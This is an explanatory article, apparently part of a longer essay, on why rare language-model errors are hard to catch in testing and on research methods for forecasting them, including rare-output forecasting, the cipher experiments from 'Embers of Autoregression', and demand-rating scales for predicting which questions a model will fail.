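The model also has to get the question wrong during the test. If it fails on half of such questions, the test has only about a 5% chance of producing an error, while users will receive about 50 wrong answers. Someone then has to notice the error among 10,000 answers.

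Now suppose 1,000 equally rare kinds of question together make up 1% of queries. The test will contain about 100 of these questions, covering about 95 different kinds. The developer could find and fix dozens of failures and still release a model with about 905 kinds untested.

The gap is even larger for real tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions a day for models in use. Users' questions also change after release. Before the screenshots spread, almost nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat, so a random sample of earlier searches would probably not have included it.

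Targeted testing avoids the problem of rarity. A developer who writes 200 questions of a kind that makes up 1 in 100,000 queries gets as many examples as 20 million random queries would provide. Even if the model fails on only 1% of them, the chance of seeing at least one error is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. But someone first has to think of that kind of question. Failures of other companies' models are a good source of ideas, because different models often fail on the same task for the same reason.

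To estimate how often users will see an error, a developer has to multiply the error rate on a targeted test by the share of user queries that are of the tested kind. For example, a model that fails on 30% of a kind of question that makes up 1 in 100,000 queries will produce about three such errors per million queries.

### Forecasting rare outputs from small tests

Jones and colleagues tried to get more information from small tests. They studied harmful outputs, such as instructions for making dangerous chemicals, but ordinary mistakes can also be rare. For each query, they estimated p, the probability that it would produce a harmful answer, rather than recording whether one answer was harmful. A query that looks safe when asked once may still have a p of 1%.

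They then examined how the highest p in a set rises with n, the number of queries in it. Their method assumes that it approximately follows

−ln p = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants fitted to the ten riskiest queries in the test. Suppose the highest p is 0.1% among 100 queries and 1% among 1,000. The value of −ln p has then fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in n, the highest p will be about 4.6% among 10,000 queries and 13% among 100,000.

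The researchers tested two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions, which lacked the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a rough warning is still useful when the test contained no harmful answers. The method requires the test queries to resemble real ones. The developer also has to define the unwanted output in advance, so the method can forecast a rare failure that someone is already looking for but can't reveal a new kind.

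### Predictions from the training task

Developers could use a theory to decide where to look for failures. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) derived predictions from the fact that language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of internet text. They expected models to do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of equal complexity, and worse when the right answer is improbable text. They expected improbable inputs to reduce performance too, but less than improbable answers.

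The prediction about answers follows from Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of an output given an input to two other quantities:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first term on the right measures how well the output fits the input, and the second how common the output is in general. When only one output is possible, the first term should determine the answer, because it is zero for every other output. But a model estimates these probabilities imperfectly, so a wrong output may keep some probability. Suppose a model's estimate of the first term is 100 times higher for the right answer than for a wrong one, but the wrong answer is 1,000 times more common. The odds of the right answer are then 100 × 1/1,000, or 1 to 10, and the model will usually output the wrong one. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should look as if the models did this calculation,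 not that they actually do it.

To test this, the researchers asked GPT-4 to decode three sets of sentences written in a cipher that moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet. The first set was 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" For the second, they replaced some words with less likely ones of the same length to make improbable sentences. For the third, they shuffled the words in those sentences to make very improbable ones, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

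When each letter had been moved forward 13 places in the alphabet, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly but only 13% of the shuffled ones. A person who moves each letter back 13 places should do about equally well on both. A lack of spelling knowledge probably doesn't explain the gap, because GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words in a separate test.

McCoy and colleagues found similar effects in other tasks.

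| Task given to GPT-4 | More probable version | Less probable version |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse a list of words | 97% (answer is an ordinary sentence) | 53% (answer is improbable) |
| Translate into Pig Latin, a children's word game | 42% (usual rules) | 23% (rare rules) |
| Put a sentence into the 13-place cipher | 21% (ordinary input) | 11% (improbable input) |

A model can drift far from the correct answer towards more familiar text. For example, when given "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" in a rarer cipher that moves letters 12 places, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The theory predicts that such errors will be more common with the rarer cipher and that the output will tend to be fluent English, but it does not predict which wrong sentence the model will produce.

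### Retests on newer models

GPT-4 answered these questions without reasoning first, but a later model that reasons at length had the same weakness. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests with OpenAI's o1-preview. Its accuracy on the cipher task ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It did much better than GPT-4 overall, but the gap between probable and improbable answers was about as wide.

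Rare tasks caused o1-preview much less trouble. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%), although it used far more tokens for the rare version. The accuracy gap reappeared on harder versions of the tasks. For example, when all the words began with "i", it sorted them less accurately into reverse alphabetical order than into alphabetical order.

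Models also do not always reason step by step when it could help. In one example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o wrote out every letter and decoded a cipher correctly, but when asked to encode a message, it answered immediately and got it wrong.

In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) looked for the same kind of bias in small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models. They gave the models strings of random letters and asked how many places a cipher had shifted each letter. Random letters contain no hidden message, so all 26 shifts were equally plausible. Each model still favoured some shifts over others, and the pattern differed between models. This supports the idea that models have preferences that don't come from the question, but the experiment didn't measure whether those preferences cause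 errors. The differences between models also suggest that a general theory can't predict each model's preferences.

These retests don't cover the frontier models of late 2026. They also test only text, although similar reasoning fits many errors with pictures, such as the clocks that show 10:10. Song and colleagues likewise cite research that points to training on next-token prediction as the cause when models fail to suppress a familiar response.

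Errors are much easier to explain than to predict, because almost any wrong answer can seem probable in hindsight. McCoy and colleagues avoided this problem by deciding which sentences were improbable before they tested the models. The theory also doesn't explain some failures, such as generated hands with six fingers and the advice to drive a short distance to collect a gift card.

### Predictions from the demands of a task

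Another approach is to rate the abilities each question requires, because a benchmark average doesn't show which questions a model will get wrong. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated each question on 18 scales. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, knowledge of different subjects, and other features of the question, such as how unusual it is. A rating of 0 means the question doesn't make that demand, and the highest rating is 5 or above.

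A language model used written rules to rate the demands of 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on several ability scales. The researchers then tested 15 models on these questions and defined a model's ability on each scale as the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question demands a 4 on the second scale and the model has only a 2. Comparing abilities with demands also shows which ability the model lacks.

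To make their predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each model, using the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. They report the results as AUROC, which is the probability that the program gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. AUROC is more informative than the share of correct predictions. Because o1 answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, a program that always predicted success for o1 would be right just as often without identifying any failures.

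| Questions predicted | Average AUROC | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.04 |

The last column shows how far the predicted chances of success were from the actual success rates. These gaps were small even on new benchmarks, so the program could estimate how many questions a model would get wrong better than it could identify which ones. On new tasks, the ratings also did slightly better than a Llama model trained to predict success from the question text, which scored 0.79.

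*Nature* published the study in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. Microsoft's summary, *ADeLe*, reports that predictions were about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. In the 2025 preprint, however, 0.88 is the AUROC for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, and the AUROC on new tasks is 0.85. AUROC is not the share of correct predictions. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the study's ratings as inputs for programs that predict failure before a model has written its answer.

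The method may be least useful for viral failures. A question about the r's in "strawberry" makes low demands on every ability people would think of, so the ratings would suggest success, but none of the scales measures how a tokeniser splits a word. The collection also contains few difficult questions about space and physical objects, which limits what the program can learn about cases like the car wash.

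Newer models may also be harder to predict. When Zhou and colleagues left out whole benchmarks, the AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models but by only 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. They attribute much of the loss to gaps in the training questions, including a shortage of problems hard enough for the strongest models, so a wider collection might help. The preprint's newest models date from around the start of 2025, so its scores don't describe current models.

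### Known kinds and particular examples

The number of failures of a known kind is arguably predictable even when the individual failures are not. Suppose a program accurately estimates that a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. If the outcomes are independent, the model will usually get between 270 and 330 wrong. But the best prediction for each question is still that the model will get it right, so the program can closely predict the number of errors without predicting which questions the model will get wrong.

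The evidence supports this position for kinds of failure that researchers have already described and measured. McCoy and colleagues predicted which group of sentences GPT-4 would do worse on, and the prediction also held for o1-preview. Zhou and colleagues' forecasts were also more reliable for groups of questions than for individual ones.

The position is less reassuring about viral failures, because the public often discovers a kind of failure and an example of it at the same time. A broad kind, such as "questions whose usual answer is wrong", covers the car wash, the five-legged puma and Alice's brother, but it also covers countless questions that models answer correctly, so it gives a developer little idea of what to test. A narrow kind, such as "whether to drive to a car wash 50 metres away", is specific enough to test, but it is already the viral example. The useful category between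 them is requirements that something be present, such as having the car at the car wash. Li and colleagues did not measure how often models miss such requirements until after the car wash question had spread.

Error rates can vary widely even within a well-chosen category. GPT-4 almost always failed one version of the family problem and almost always solved another with the same structure, so an error rate based on a few versions could be badly wrong for the next one. Error rates also go out of date. GPT-4 did much worse at forming acronyms from second letters than from first letters, but o1-preview did almost equally well at both. A useful forecast therefore has to specify the model and its version, the kind of question and the expected error rate. OpenAI warned in advance that Sora had trouble depicting eating, but gave no error rate.
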